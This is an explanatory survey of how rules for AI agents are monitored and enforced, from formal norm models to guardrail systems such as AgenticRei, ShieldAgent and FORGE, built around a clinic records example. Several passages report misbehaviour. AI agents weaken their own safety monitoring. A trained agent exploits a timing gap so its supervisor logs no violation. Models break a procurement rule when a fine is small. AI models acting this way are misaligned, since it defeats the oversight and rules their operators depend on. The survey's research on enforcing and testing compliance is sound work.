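Fornara, Roshankish and Colombetti (2021), in *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions*, make the creation of duties part of how a rule is written. Their model, T-NORM, nests one instruction inside another. The outer instruction states which event creates a duty, and the inner one states what fulfils or violates it. One of their examples is a rule for Milan's limited-traffic area, under which anyone who enters between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. has to pay 6 euros within 24 hours. Each entry into the area creates a new duty for the owner of the vehicle, and the monitor computes the deadline from the time of entry. R3 would look roughly like this:

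```
ON    a sending that violates R2, at time t
THEN  COMPUTE deadline = t + 72 hours
      CREATE duty d for the agent
      ON    a report of this sending BEFORE deadline
      THEN  d is fulfilled
      ELSE  d is violated
```

The rule works as an obligation, though nothing in it is labelled as one, because doing the action fulfils it and missing the deadline violates it. If the drafter swaps the two outcomes, the rule becomes a prohibition. Modgil and colleagues treat a time-limited prohibition as an obligation not to act. Fornara and colleagues object that a single act can fulfil an obligation, but holding back once does not fulfil a prohibition. Their example is a rule that Italian libraries may not lend a DVD until two years after its release. Each release creates one prohibition that covers all the libraries, and any number of them can violate it. If the clinics ran twenty agents,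 one such entry could cover them all, but it would not name an agent until one of them broke the rule.

T-NORM states exceptions separately from the rules they limit, so the drafter doesn't have to rewrite a rule already in force. Some exceptions stop a duty from arising, as when an ambulance enters the Milan zone. Others stop a particular action from counting as a violation, as when a schoolteacher borrows a new DVD. An unrelated event can also lift a duty, as when the house of somebody in quarantine catches fire.

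R4 fits the schoolteacher pattern because it depends on the agent's role and the state of emergency at the moment of sending. In the temporal formulas, R4 had to appear in both R2 and the trigger of R3. If a recorded violation of R2 triggers R3 instead, R4 only has to modify R2.

Keeping track of which rules are in force takes extra computation. Roshankish and Fornara, in *A Methodology for Formalizing Different Types of Norms*, discuss a ban on littering within a certain distance of a bin. A drafter can make nearness to a bin the activation condition, so that the ban switches on and off as people walk around, or can ban "littering near a bin" and leave the ban in force permanently. The first version lets people find out whether the ban applies to them and plan accordingly. The second takes less computation if the monitor only has to detect violations, because it doesn't have to compute every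 activation. R1 can be written either way, and the formula in the previous section corresponds to the second version.

### A state machine for the rules

In *Normative Multiagent Systems*, Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016) treat the whole rule system as a state machine that runs beside the environment. It has a set *Q* of normative states, a starting state *q*₀ and two functions. The first, δₙ(*s*, *q*), gives the set of joint actions that the rules forbid when the environment is in state *s* and the rule system is in state *q*. The second, δᵤ(*q*, *s′*), gives the rule system's next state when the environment moves to a new state *s′*.

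Most earlier models effectively have only one normative state, so an action forbidden in some state of the environment is forbidden whenever that state recurs. Huang and colleagues prove that such static systems cannot always do what a designer wants. For example, suppose a producer can serve only one customer at a time, and two customers both keep placing orders. If a static rule forbids serving one of them when both are waiting, that customer never gets anything. If it forbids neither, the producer may serve the same customer forever. A rule system with two normative states can alternate between the customers and guarantee that both get their goods.

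For the clinics, *s* would include the agent's role, the patient's region and the task stage, and *q* would be the register. Two afternoons can look identical in *s* although the agent owes the privacy officer a report on only one of them. Keeping *q* separate gives people and programs a place to look up the current rules. It adds no expressive power, because an engineer could add the open duties to *s* and manage without *q*. *A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*, by Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues, uses a single shared store for the state of the environment and the norms and sanctions in force.

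Huang and colleagues also ask whether a newcomer could work out the current rules just by watching. In one of their examples, a new customer sees only who else is waiting for the same producer. The producer may be serving customers in a fixed rotation or in the order of their requests, and the newcomer may never see anything that distinguishes the two. This is a good argument for having the monitor tell agents which rules bind them, since an agent may have no other way to find out.

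### Refusing an action and demanding one

Modgil and colleagues describe two ways to make agents follow rules. Regimentation makes violations impossible, while enforcement allows them but has the system detect them and respond, usually with a sanction. They choose enforcement because the companies in their scenarios are autonomous and may decide to break a contract.

A monitor that can refuse tool calls can regiment R1 and R2. It can keep the clinical notes closed by refusing the call that opens them. It can also regiment R5, even though R5 is an obligation, by holding each letter until a clinician has signed it. If the clinician never signs, the letter never goes out and nobody has broken the rule.

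R3 is different because the agent can violate it by doing nothing. In that case the agent makes no call that the monitor could refuse, and refusing other calls would not get a report to the privacy officer. For this reason, Roshankish and Fornara describe obligations as very difficult to regiment.

The model of Huang and colleagues avoids this problem because its agents have to take some permitted action in every round. It can therefore make the producer serve a particular customer by forbidding every action that leaves that customer out. The clinics' agent can choose to make no call at all, so a monitor that refused every call except the report to the privacy officer would not guarantee the report. It would also stop the agent's lawful work for other patients in the meantime.

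Sometimes software can perform the duty itself, as the system in *Enforcing the GDPR* does when it causes an erasure. The clinics could send the privacy officer an automatic notice of each breach. If the report also has to explain why the agent sent the record, the agent or a member of staff still has to provide that explanation.

Otherwise, the monitor can remind the agent, pass the matter on or trigger a sanction. Reminders are easy with a register, because it contains every open duty and its deadline. As future work, Modgil and colleagues suggest studying what happened before earlier violations to identify "danger states", and adding these to the networks. For instance, if the permitted supplier tells the repair workshop that a part is out of stock, the repair duty would enter a danger state before anyone has missed the deadline. For R3, a warning 24 hours before the deadline may be enough.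 Joshi and colleagues assign open duties to an obligation manager in AgenticRei, their policy system for AI agents.

A further rule can handle escalation. In the plaza example, Mellema and Dignum add a rule that obliges a bystander to call out anyone who litters, and another that obliges a third person to call out a bystander who stays silent. Similarly, a violation of R3 could activate a duty for the clinic's manager to report the breach within a day. The register would then hold an entry addressed to someone else, who may be more likely to act.

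Sanctions are the least certain of these remedies for language-model agents. Modgil and colleagues assume self-interested agents that comply when they would lose more than they gain by a violation. It isn't clear that a fine or a bad mark would deter a language model. The clinics could instead withdraw the agent's access to the sending tool or hand its cases to a person. That would limit further harm whatever the agent's motives, though it would not produce the missing report.

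### Do the entries have a fixed meaning?

Someone who prefers formulas might object that "activated" and "expired" are just database labels, which different programmers could update in different ways. In the traffic warden example, the order of two checks can turn a violation into a fulfilment. As Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum point out in *Norms in Multiagent Systems*, a declarative rule must be translated into an operational form before a system can implement it, and a loose translation would allow such differences.

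The main register models avoid this by defining the translation exactly. Modgil and colleagues write the required state as a list of alternatives, each of which labels an arrow to "not violated". They then negate the whole list to get the labels for the arrows to "violated". For R3, the alternatives are that the agent reported in time or that the 72 hours are not over. The negation is that the agent did not report in time and the 72 hours are over, so the rule can be violated in exactly one way.

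Fornara and colleagues translate each rule into three production rules, which are if-then instructions that a program runs against a store of facts. One creates the duty, another responds if the agent performs the action, and the last responds if the deadline passes first. A web standard defines how production rules run, and the paper specifies that exceptions run before ordinary rules when several apply. The ontology language that T-NORM uses to describe events treats a missing fact as unknown, so a reasoner for that language could not conclude that nobody had paid just because no payment was recorded. The production rule draws that conclusion when the deadline passes.

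Huang and colleagues combine the environment and the rule system into a single state machine, which standard methods can check against temporal formulas. A register can therefore be as precise as a formula, and a designer can use formulas to verify it.

Comparing the models with each other strengthens the objection. Unlike a temporal formula, a register entry has a fixed meaning only within its own model. Roshankish and Fornara note that researchers have not agreed on a set of rule types, and that papers usually don't state which types their models can express. Of the two versions of R3 above, the five-field entry stays in force after a missed deadline until the agent reports, while the nested rule only records a violation. The clinics would have to choose one and write down what it means.

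Defining each entry precisely also does not determine what the agent should do when two entries conflict. Modgil and colleagues keep their networks independent so that the monitor can add or remove rules while it runs. If one rule required the agent to send a record and another forbade sending it, their register would list both as in force. T-NORM would resolve the conflict only if someone had already written an exception for it.

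## Working out at each step which rules prevail

When a register lists both a duty to send a record and a ban on sending it, a monitor must determine which rule prevails before approving the next call. Defeasible logic does this by treating the rules as premises in an argument. Before each action, a program works out what follows from the current facts and all the rules, including their exceptions.

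Ordinary logic is a poor fit for working out which rules prevail because it is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never invalidates a conclusion. With rules of conduct, a new fact can remove a duty. *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) takes an example from Plato's *Republic*, in which people should return what they have borrowed, but not a weapon whose owner has since gone mad. Defeasible logic allows new information to overturn an earlier conclusion in this way.

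### Facts, rules and priorities

Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, sets out a defeasible deontic logic in which a theory has four parts:

- **Facts** describe the present situation, such as "the agent is in the care role".
- **Counts-as rules** give facts an official meaning. For example, a click on "approve" may count as a clinician's sign-off.
- **Regulative rules** produce obligations and prohibitions.
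- **A priority relation** lists pairs of rules and states which one in each pair is stronger.

A rule can be strict, defeasible or a defeater. Strict rules have no exceptions, while defeasible rules hold unless something overrides them. A defeater can only block a conclusion.

Permissions that work as exceptions are defeaters. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) give an abstract example in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*. A defeasible rule forbids *c* whenever *a* holds, and a defeater for *c* applies whenever *b* holds. If both hold, *c* is permitted, though it would stay forbidden if the ban were strict. To make *c* obligatory, the drafter would need a defeasible rule that requires *c* and ranks above the ban.

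R2 and R4 fit this pattern:

```
R2:  IF region_A(p) AND outside(q) AND no_consent(p, q)
     THEN NORMALLY FORBID send(p, q)

R4:  IF care_role AND emergency
     THEN BLOCK A BAN ON send(p, q)
```

Neither rule mentions the other, so the clinics can add or delete R4 without rewriting R2.

The condition "no_consent" can mean either that no consent is recorded or that consent was refused. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) expresses norms in answer set programming, a form of logic programming with two kinds of negation. "not p" is true if the program cannot prove *p*, while "-p" is true only if the program can prove that *p* is false. An empty consent register therefore supports "not consent", and a recorded refusal supports "-consent". Neufeld's translation adds the negation of every listed fact that is absent from the current state, so it treats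 an empty register and a refusal alike. That is right for R2, which requires consent, but it also means that the program treats an unreported emergency as no emergency.

### The test a conclusion has to pass

To establish that the agent must not send a record, the program does three things:

1. It finds a rule for the ban whose conditions all hold.
2. It collects every rule that points the other way, including defeaters.
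3. It checks that each of these opposing rules fails, either because one of its conditions does not hold or because an applicable rule on the side of the ban is stronger.

The ban stands only if every opposing rule fails. (It also falls if the facts and strict rules alone prove the opposite.) Here is the result for the patient from region A, who has not consented to anything:

| Monday | Emergency? | R2 | R4 | Result |
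|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00. Sending to the laboratory | No | Applies | Does not apply | Ban stands |
| 11:05. Sending to the hospital | Yes | Applies, but R4 defeats it | Applies | No ban |
| After 13:00. Any further sending | No | Applies | Does not apply | Ban stands |

At 13:00 the program starts over with the new facts, finds that R4 no longer applies, and derives the ban again, so nobody has to switch R2 back on.

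The stronger rule in step 3 does not have to be the rule from step 1, which makes it easy to add an exception to an exception. Suppose the clinics leave R2 and R4 unchanged but adopt a rule that psychiatric records never leave the group without consent, and rank it above R4. In an emergency, R4 still opposes the ban on sending such a record, but the new rule outranks R4, so the ban stands.

SPINdle, the theorem prover that Neufeld uses, also logs each rule as applicable, discarded or defeated. With this log, rather than just a list of the rules in force, the clinics can distinguish a sending that R4 excused from one that R2 never covered because the patient lived in region B.

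The disadvantage of starting afresh is that the logic has no memory. R3 gives the agent until Thursday to report Monday's breach, but Thursday's facts don't include that breach unless another component has stored it. A monitor would still need a register, or formulas about past events, to supply a fact such as "unreported breach, due Thursday 10:00".

Speed is less of a problem. The time to compute all the conclusions is proportional to the size of the theory, and SPINdle can process thousands of rules in under three seconds. This logic has no variables, so the program first has to fill in the patient and recipient from the pending call.

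### When nobody has ranked two rules

The priority relation contains only the rankings somebody has entered. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) treats it as an unrestricted relation between pairs of rules. Suppose the clinics introduce a duty to send every discharge summary to the patient's family doctor, who is outside the group, and forget to rank it against R2. For a region A patient who has not consented, both the duty and R2's ban apply and neither is stronger, so each fails the test because the other opposes it.

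The program then proves neither obligation. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) states that if a theory does not prove that something is obligatory, its opposite is permitted. The agent may therefore send the summary or keep it, and the monitor reports no violation in either case. Neither rule binds the agent because the drafter neglected to rank them, so a monitor of this kind should alert a person whenever two unranked rules cancel each other out.

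Piazza and Sabatini object that this cautious way of handling conflicts discards obligations too early. Their logic is "credulous", meaning that it accepts as many obligations as can hold together. If two obligations conflict, it produces alternative sets. For the discharge summary, one set would contain the duty to send and the other the ban. This keeps the conflict visible, but someone still has to choose between the sets before the agent acts.

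Another option is to remove conflicts before the monitor runs. *VEPA* (2026) describes a guardrail for language-model agents whose policy may not contain conflicting rules, meaning rules that give opposite decisions on at least one event. R2 and R4 conflict because they give opposite decisions on the hospital sending at 11:05, so the drafter would have to narrow R2 to exclude emergencies. Every event that the policy covers then gets exactly one decision. *VEPA* also addresses the danger that a new rule, added to fix one failure, will overturn decisions that the old policy got right. A priority list carries the same danger, since one new entry can reverse the outcome of many cases.

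### The normative supervisor

Neufeld tested defeasible logic on reinforcement-learning agents, which learn which action brings the most reward in each situation. The agents had already been trained, without the rules. A separate program, the normative supervisor, applied the rules before each agent made its next move.

At every step, the agent describes its situation to the supervisor and lists the actions open to it. One translator turns the description into facts, and another turns the written norms into rules. To keep the prover fast, the second translator generates counts-as rules only when their context holds. The supervisor then deletes the actions that would break a rule, and the agent picks the remaining action it values most.

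Counts-as rules connect broad duties to specific moves. In one of Neufeld's tests, the video-game character Pac-Man has a single duty, to be benevolent. Eating a ghost counts as eating a person, and eating a person counts as not being benevolent. Moving north counts as eating a ghost if there is an edible ghost in that direction. In that case, the prover derives that Pac-Man must not move north. R1 needs similar links, because a tool call is unlikely to be labelled "opening clinical notes".

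Neufeld built a fast and a thorough version of the filter. The fast version runs the prover once and deletes every action the prover shows to be forbidden. It has trouble with duties that the agent can fulfil in more than one way. If the agent must negotiate and either of two actions would count as negotiating, neither is obligatory by itself, and the fast version cannot derive that all other actions are forbidden. The thorough version checks, for every action on the list, whether any duty would be unfulfilled if the agent took that action, which takes longer.

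When every available action breaks a rule, the supervisor allows a "lesser evil". The thorough version allows whichever action causes the fewest violations, and the fast version uses a similar score. A drafter can give a rule more weight by adding a second version of it, so that breaking it counts twice.

Counting violations is a crude measure of harm because the total depends on how the drafter divided up the rules. If the clinics split R2 into one rule about diagnoses and another about addresses, a single unlawful sending could count as two violations and so rank as worse than missing R3's deadline. The clinics' agent can usually avoid having to choose between violations by doing nothing, but if a letter is due by noon and no clinician has signed it, both sending it and holding it back break a rule.

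### Results from Pac-Man

In Pac-Man, the player collects food in a maze while avoiding ghosts. After eating a "power pellet", Pac-Man can eat the ghosts for 200 points each. Neufeld's main rule forbids this, so obeying it costs the agent points. The maze had one blue and one orange ghost, and each row below covers 1,000 games:

| Rules | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
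|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| Eat no ghosts, with an extra rule protecting blue ones | 90.6% | 1,208 | 0.002 | 0.034 |
| Eat no ghosts, but orange ones are permitted | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Eat no ghosts, and stay out of areas that contain needed food | 0% | −175 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With the basic ban, the agent ate 0.043 ghosts per game instead of 1.74 and won about as often as before. The permission to eat orange ghosts is the closest match to R4, because it lifts a general ban in one kind of case. With it, the agent ate almost as many orange ghosts as it had without a supervisor, and no blue ones. In the last row, the agent followed the rules even though this made winning impossible.

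Neufeld found that every violation of the basic ban happened when Pac-Man had no lawful move, usually because it was trapped between two edible ghosts. Neufeld also proved that only two kinds of position in this maze leave Pac-Man without a lawful move. The logic therefore worked as intended, but the supervisor considers only the next move, so it cannot steer the agent away from a trap. Neufeld compares this to a self-driving car whose route takes it down a one-way street to a private road. By the time the supervisor intervenes, the car can only trespass or reverse illegally. The clinics' agent could similarly end up with no lawful move if it promised a record to another hospital before checking for consent.

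The checks were fast enough for the game. The theory for a given moment rarely had more than 50 rules, and SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 97 at most. Choosing a lesser evil took 45.6 milliseconds on average.

In a much smaller maze with one ghost, supervision lowered the agent's performance more. The agent ate no ghosts, but its win rate fell from 68.5% to 46.6% and its average score fell from 442 to 25. It had learned a strategy that relied on moves the supervisor now removed.

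Neufeld therefore also used the supervisor during training. When the supervisor removed forbidden moves, the agent learned to exploit a quirk of the game. If Pac-Man and the ghost reached the power pellet at the same moment, the ghost became edible only after the supervisor had approved the move. With the supervisor running, the agent ate 0.138 ghosts per game on average this way, and the supervisor reported no violations. An extra rule that forbade Pac-Man to enter the pellet's square stopped this.

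Penalising violations during training worked better. With the supervisor also active during play, the agent won 86.3% of its games and ate 0.001 ghosts per game. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) developed another method that trains agents to minimise penalties for breaking norms, and tested it on rules with exceptions and time limits.

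These results come from games in which the supervisor has accurate facts and the agent has at most five moves. A language-model agent can write an unlimited number of tool calls, so a supervisor cannot list them all and filter the list, but it could check each call the agent proposes. The thorough version suits this well, since it would need only one run of the prover per call.

### AgenticRei

Joshi and colleagues check proposed calls in this way with AgenticRei, which runs in the software that carries calls from the agent to its tools. It intercepts every tool call and every message to another agent after the agent's framework has checked the format. It reduces the call to a subject, an action and a resource. In the hospital example, the sending at 11:05 would become "records agent, send, this patient's record". AgenticRei collects any credentials that come with the call and discards those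 from issuers that are not trusted under the policy.

Next, a logic engine compares the call with a store of policies. It returns "permit", "prohibit" or, if no rule covers the call or an error occurs, "default-deny". The language model has no part in this decision. If the answer is "permit", the call goes ahead, and AgenticRei adds the text of any resulting duty to the tool's output for the agent to act on. Otherwise, the agent gets a message explaining that the call violates policy.

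The policies can contain permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations, which release an agent from an obligation. Joshi and colleagues combine all four in an example about payments:

- An agent may not make high-value payments on its own.
- It may make them with a credential from the treasury authority. A priority statement ranks this permission above the ban.
- Each payment made under this permission creates a duty to file a report with the US financial-crime agency within 15 days.
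- A dispensation waives the report if the other party belongs to an exempt class. A second priority statement ranks the waiver above the duty.

R4 lifts a ban, whereas the waiver is a dispensation, which lifts a duty. For example, the clinics could use a dispensation to excuse the agent from reporting a breach that the privacy officer has already discovered.

Many policy engines don't let policy writers rank individual rules. According to Joshi and colleagues, a prohibition in Cedar always overrides a permission, and OPA, the engine that runs Rego policies, resolves conflicts by the order in which it loads them. In Cedar, a separate permission like R4 could therefore never override R2, and the drafter would have to write the emergency into R2 as an exception. In AgenticRei, the policy itself states that R4 outranks R2, so auditors can read the ranking and a higher authority can control it.

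AgenticRei can also apply a rule to a whole class. In one example, a policy forbids agents to read protected health information, and a separate set of definitions lists treatment plans as a kind of protected health information, so the ban covers treatment plans without naming them. If someone later adds genetic test results to the class, the ban covers those too. This saves the policy's author from listing every type of record, but it makes the ban depend on whoever maintains the definitions. If nobody classifies a new type of record, the ban does not cover it, and a broad permission elsewhere in the policy could let agents read it.

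For each decision, the audit record stores the rule that matched, the time the check took, the issuers of the credentials and a hash that identifies the version of the policy files in use. It stores the names of attributes but not their values. If someone disputed the 11:05 sending, the clinics could show which rule decided the case, but they would need the trace to prove there was an emergency. The software only adds to the record, but nothing in the record would reveal tampering.

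In preliminary measurements on one machine, each check took less than 10 milliseconds in total. The logic engine took under a millisecond, and communication between programs took the rest. The engine is fast partly because the store contains only stable rules, so the engine can work out many of their consequences in advance. The store does not track an agent's session, so each request would have to include the agent's role, the task stage and any emergency, and another component would have to keep this information up to date.

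R3 would also need extra work, because every duty in the examples follows from an action that the policy permits, whereas R3 follows from one that it forbids. If AgenticRei blocks that action, R3 never arises. If the record gets out by a route that AgenticRei does not control, there is no permission to which the policy's author could have attached the duty.

Joshi and colleagues demonstrate AgenticRei, a prototype, on five example policies, but they report no experiment on how many violations it prevents or how often agents carry out the duties it gives them. Its simulated credential check compares the issuer's name with a list of trusted issuers and does not verify a cryptographic signature. AgenticRei also lacks a tool for finding conflicts before a policy goes into use, so a policy author who forgets a priority statement gets no warning.

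### Exceptions in a fixed order

CO-SLEEC, a design for robots, ranks exceptions by the order in which the drafter writes them, with later exceptions overriding earlier ones. Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a care robot that must open the curtains when the user asks. If the user is undressed, the robot refuses and explains why. If the user is also very distressed, the robot gives a warning and opens the curtains.

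R2 and R4 fit into one rule of this kind:

```
WHEN send_request THEN send
UNLESS region_A AND outside AND no_consent IN WHICH CASE refuse
UNLESS care_role AND emergency IN WHICH CASE send
```

At 10:00 only the first exception holds, so the agent refuses. At 11:05 both hold, so it sends the record.

CO-SLEEC builds these rules into the robot's own behaviour instead of using a monitor to judge that behaviour from outside. A programmer writes a default version of each task and another version for every exception. One component detects changes in context, and another activates the matching version. When the user makes a request, the robot runs whichever version is active. Casadei and colleagues have implemented this in ROS, a widely used software framework for robots, but report no experiments.

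The paper describes the active exception in words as the last one whose condition holds, but its formula also requires all the earlier conditions to hold. If the user is distressed but dressed, the robot gives a warning before opening the curtains under the verbal definition. Under the formula, no exception is active, so the robot opens them without a warning.

The order of exceptions settles conflicts only within a single rule. If a second rule requires the robot to keep the room dark while the user has a migraine, and the user asks for the curtains to be opened, the two rules require different responses and the order does not rank one above the other.

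## Letting a language model decide which rules apply

CO-SLEEC's care robot opens the curtains for an undressed user only if the user is very distressed. Ranking the exceptions doesn't determine whether a particular user is very distressed, and the other formal methods don't answer such questions either. R4 can be written as a formula, a register entry or a defeasible rule because the clinics declare each emergency, which puts one clear event in the trace.

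Many real rules contain words whose application can't be decided from a single event. Suppose the clinics drop the formal declaration and reword R4 as a lawyer might, so that an agent in the care role may send a record without consent when the patient urgently needs care and the record is necessary for it. A drafter could define "urgent" as "requested by an emergency department", but that would exclude a midwife calling from a home birth and include an emergency department catching up on last month's paperwork. More clauses would fix these two cases and miss others. A language model can read the rule, the request and the patient's notes and judge whether the request is urgent.

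Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Act*, argue that language models, unlike earlier kinds of AI, can work with an organisation's policies as people wrote them. A model can apply the same policy differently as the context changes, write out its reasons for an auditor, and extend a rule's purpose to a case its drafter did not foresee. To help with such cases, they recommend stating the reason for each rule beside it. They take this advice from research on how people comply and do not test it on agents.

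Changing a rule is also easier, because a model that reads the whole log doesn't depend on what an older monitor stored.

Designers have used language models for this in three ways. The agent can judge its own action before taking it, a separate model can judge the action, or a model can supply only the facts or the translated rules while a formal engine computes the verdict.

### The agent judges itself

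Bandara and colleagues propose that an agent follow a fixed routine before every consequential action. The agent identifies what it intends to do, reviews the rules in its prompt, and reasons in writing about whether the action complies. It then proceeds, changes its plan and checks again, or passes the decision to a person. A server logs the reasoning each time. The routine runs inside the agent, so it isn't a monitor in the sense used here, but a monitor could read the log.

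The rules come in four layers, from global rules that apply to every agent down to rules for one workflow, rules for one agent, and situational rules that apply only under certain conditions. In the paper's example of a situational rule, a person must review every change of supplier while a supply disruption lasts. Ordinary software, not the model, decides when a situational rule applies. It checks a condition, such as a disruption flag, and adds the matching rules to the prompt. For the reworded R4, either someone would have to set an "urgent" flag, or the rule would have to stay in the prompt permanently so that the model could judge urgency itself.

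The layers also complicate exceptions. If two layers conflict, the higher one wins, so a situational R4 could not override a workflow-level R2. R4 would have to become part of R2, as in Cedar.

Bandara and colleagues tested the routine on a system that manages supplies for supermarkets. They ran four scenarios ten times each with varied wording, and the agents made the right decision in 38 of the 40 runs. In both errors, the agent had the correct rules and recognised the problem but still reached the wrong conclusion. In one, it should have referred a $45,000 order to a manager because the order exceeded a $10,000 limit. Bandara and colleagues report that all 19 escalations were justified, but this figure doesn't count cases where the agent should have escalated and didn't. The routine added an average of 0.65 seconds per action.

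With only forty runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 99%. Bandara and colleagues also claim that rules work better inside an agent's reasoning than in an external filter, but they did not test an external filter. They acknowledge that the same question can get different answers on different runs, and that hostile text in the input may lead the agent to treat a forbidden action as allowed. They recommend adding a deterministic check where an organisation needs certainty.

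When an agent decides which rules apply to it, the task it is trying to finish may influence how it reads its instructions. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI described two agents that considered whether to preserve safety monitoring but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it.

### A second model judges the agent

A separate model can check the rules without also having to complete the agent's task. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is an early system of this kind. Its operator supplies a description of the agent and the rules in ordinary language. GuardAgent reads each user request and the action the agent proposes. A language model, given similar past cases as examples, writes a step-by-step plan for checking the rules and turns it into a short program. GuardAgent runs the program and allows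 or denies the action.

One of the two tests closely resembles R1. It has 316 questions about intensive-care patients, each from a user in one of three roles: physician, nursing or general administration. Each role may see only certain databases. If an administrator asks for a patient's lab results, GuardAgent should deny the request and list the databases that are off limits. The other test has 200 web tasks and six rules, such as a ban on hotel bookings by users under 18. With four underlying models, GuardAgent was right in over 98% of the medical cases and over 83% of the web cases.

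These results show that a model can match a written rule to a request when the relevant facts are clear. Each example states the user's role or age, and the role never changes partway through. None of the six web rules contains a word like "urgent" or "necessary". The tests therefore cover work that formulas already do well and omit the cases where a model would be useful.

Running a program makes the final step deterministic, but the model writes a new program for each case. Two programs could encode different interpretations of the same rule, so to explain a decision later, the clinics would have to keep each program with its verdict.

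### A model supplies a formal engine

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a model to prepare the rules in advance. GPT-4o reads policy documents, extracts individual policies with their definitions and scope, and translates them into temporal logic. It then revises vague rules until software can assign true or false to every term, and merges duplicates. ShieldAgent groups the rules by action, so a request to delete data triggers only the rules about deletion.

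When the guarded agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent uses tools and the interaction history to establish which terms are true. It does not treat every broken rule as decisive, because some of the extracted rules may be wrong. Each rule *r* has a learned weight θ, and the probability of a situation is proportional to

```
exp( sum of θ_r over all rules r that the situation satisfies )
```

ShieldAgent compares the probability of the situation in which the agent acts with that of an otherwise identical situation in which it doesn't. It allows the action if the first probability minus the second is at least ε, a threshold the operator sets.

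If R2 has a weight of 2 and no other rules apply, sending the record to the laboratory breaks R2 and holding it back doesn't. The probabilities are about 0.12 for sending and 0.88 for holding back, a difference of −0.76, so ShieldAgent blocks the call when ε is zero. If a duty to send the record has a weight of 1, the difference shrinks to −0.46, and ShieldAgent would allow the call under a more tolerant ε of −0.5. The weights partly serve as a priority relation, but they come from training data, so nobody at the clinics has decided that another rule may override R2.

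Chen and colleagues report that ShieldAgent found 90.1% of rule violations, with a false alarm rate of 4.8%, on their benchmark of web agents under attack. It missed about one violation in ten, which is a lot for a rule as serious as R2.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which has no weights. A model can translate the written policy into Datalog, a logic language for querying databases, and people check the translation before use. At run time, FORGE records which messages and tool results may have influenced each proposed action. As in Cedar, a rule that denies an action overrides any rule that allows it.

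Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on simulated customer service for an airline and a retailer, with three models and four trials per task. The agents had the written policy in their prompts with and without FORGE. Adding FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer, and the median check took less than a millisecond. Some airline rules depend on what the customer said, such as the reason for a cancellation, so the engine still relies on a correct reading of the conversation. FORGE allows a policy to call a classifier for this. For the reworded R4, a model could answer only "is this request urgent?" and "is this record necessary?", and the Datalog rules would do the rest. (Tests of C-Trace measure how often such fact extraction goes wrong.)

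### "Must" and "ought to"

A model has to recognise a rule before it can decide whether the rule applies. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) tested whether models recognise obligations from the meaning of a sentence or from words such as "must". They used 445 examples from each of several datasets, including one of duties and one of everyday sentences that express no duty. They added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to the sentences and asked models whether each one was "deontic", meaning that it expresses an obligation.

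The added words changed most of the answers. Without the words, GPT-4o classed 2% of the everyday sentences as obligations, and with them it classed 98% that way. For Llama 3.1 8B, the least affected model, the share rose from 0% to 54%. People respond to these words too, but much less. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), people's ratings of everyday sentences rose from 1.90 to 3.33 when the words were added, and GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

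The opposite error, missing a duty, matters just as much for a monitor. Without the added words, GPT-4o recognised only 6% of the sentences in the duty dataset as duties. Many written policies state duties in the plain present tense, as in "a clinician signs each letter before release", and a model with this bias might overlook them.

Two further results make the finding less worrying. First, the added words made little difference when the models had to decide whether an obligation still held in 110 scenarios where someone was unable to fulfil it. Second, Park and colleagues reduced the bias by giving the models four worked examples and asking them to reason. On average, the share of everyday sentences that the models wrongly classed as obligations fell from 88% to 28%, while the share of real duties they classed as obligations stayed at 95%.

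Asking whether a sentence is "deontic" is also an odd test, since a grammarian might call any sentence with "must" deontic. When the question was whether the sentence demands compliance in all cases, GPT-4o answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without "must". The models tested are from the GPT-4o generation, so the percentages probably don't describe current ones. Anyone who uses a model as a judge can still run the same check by rewording the policy without changing its meaning and seeing whether the verdicts change.

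### Fines, managers and deadlines

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, studied what happens when an agent knows a rule and has a reason to break it. They set up twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant. The prompt mentioned an environmental regulation for purchases over $1,000, and the agent had to recommend one of five suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, with faster delivery. The researchers varied the wording of the rule and the information about fines, and ran each combination 25 times. Here are the compliance rates for six of the models:

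| Model | "Requires", no fine mentioned | "Requires", small fine | Neutral wording, no fine mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 32% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% |

The small fine was $2,400, exactly the amount saved by choosing the cheapest uncertified supplier, and the prompt described detection as unlikely. Gemini and Gemma apparently treated the fine as a price. Modgil and colleagues recommend telling agents which sanctions they risk, but mentioning a weak sanction to these models was worse than mentioning none.

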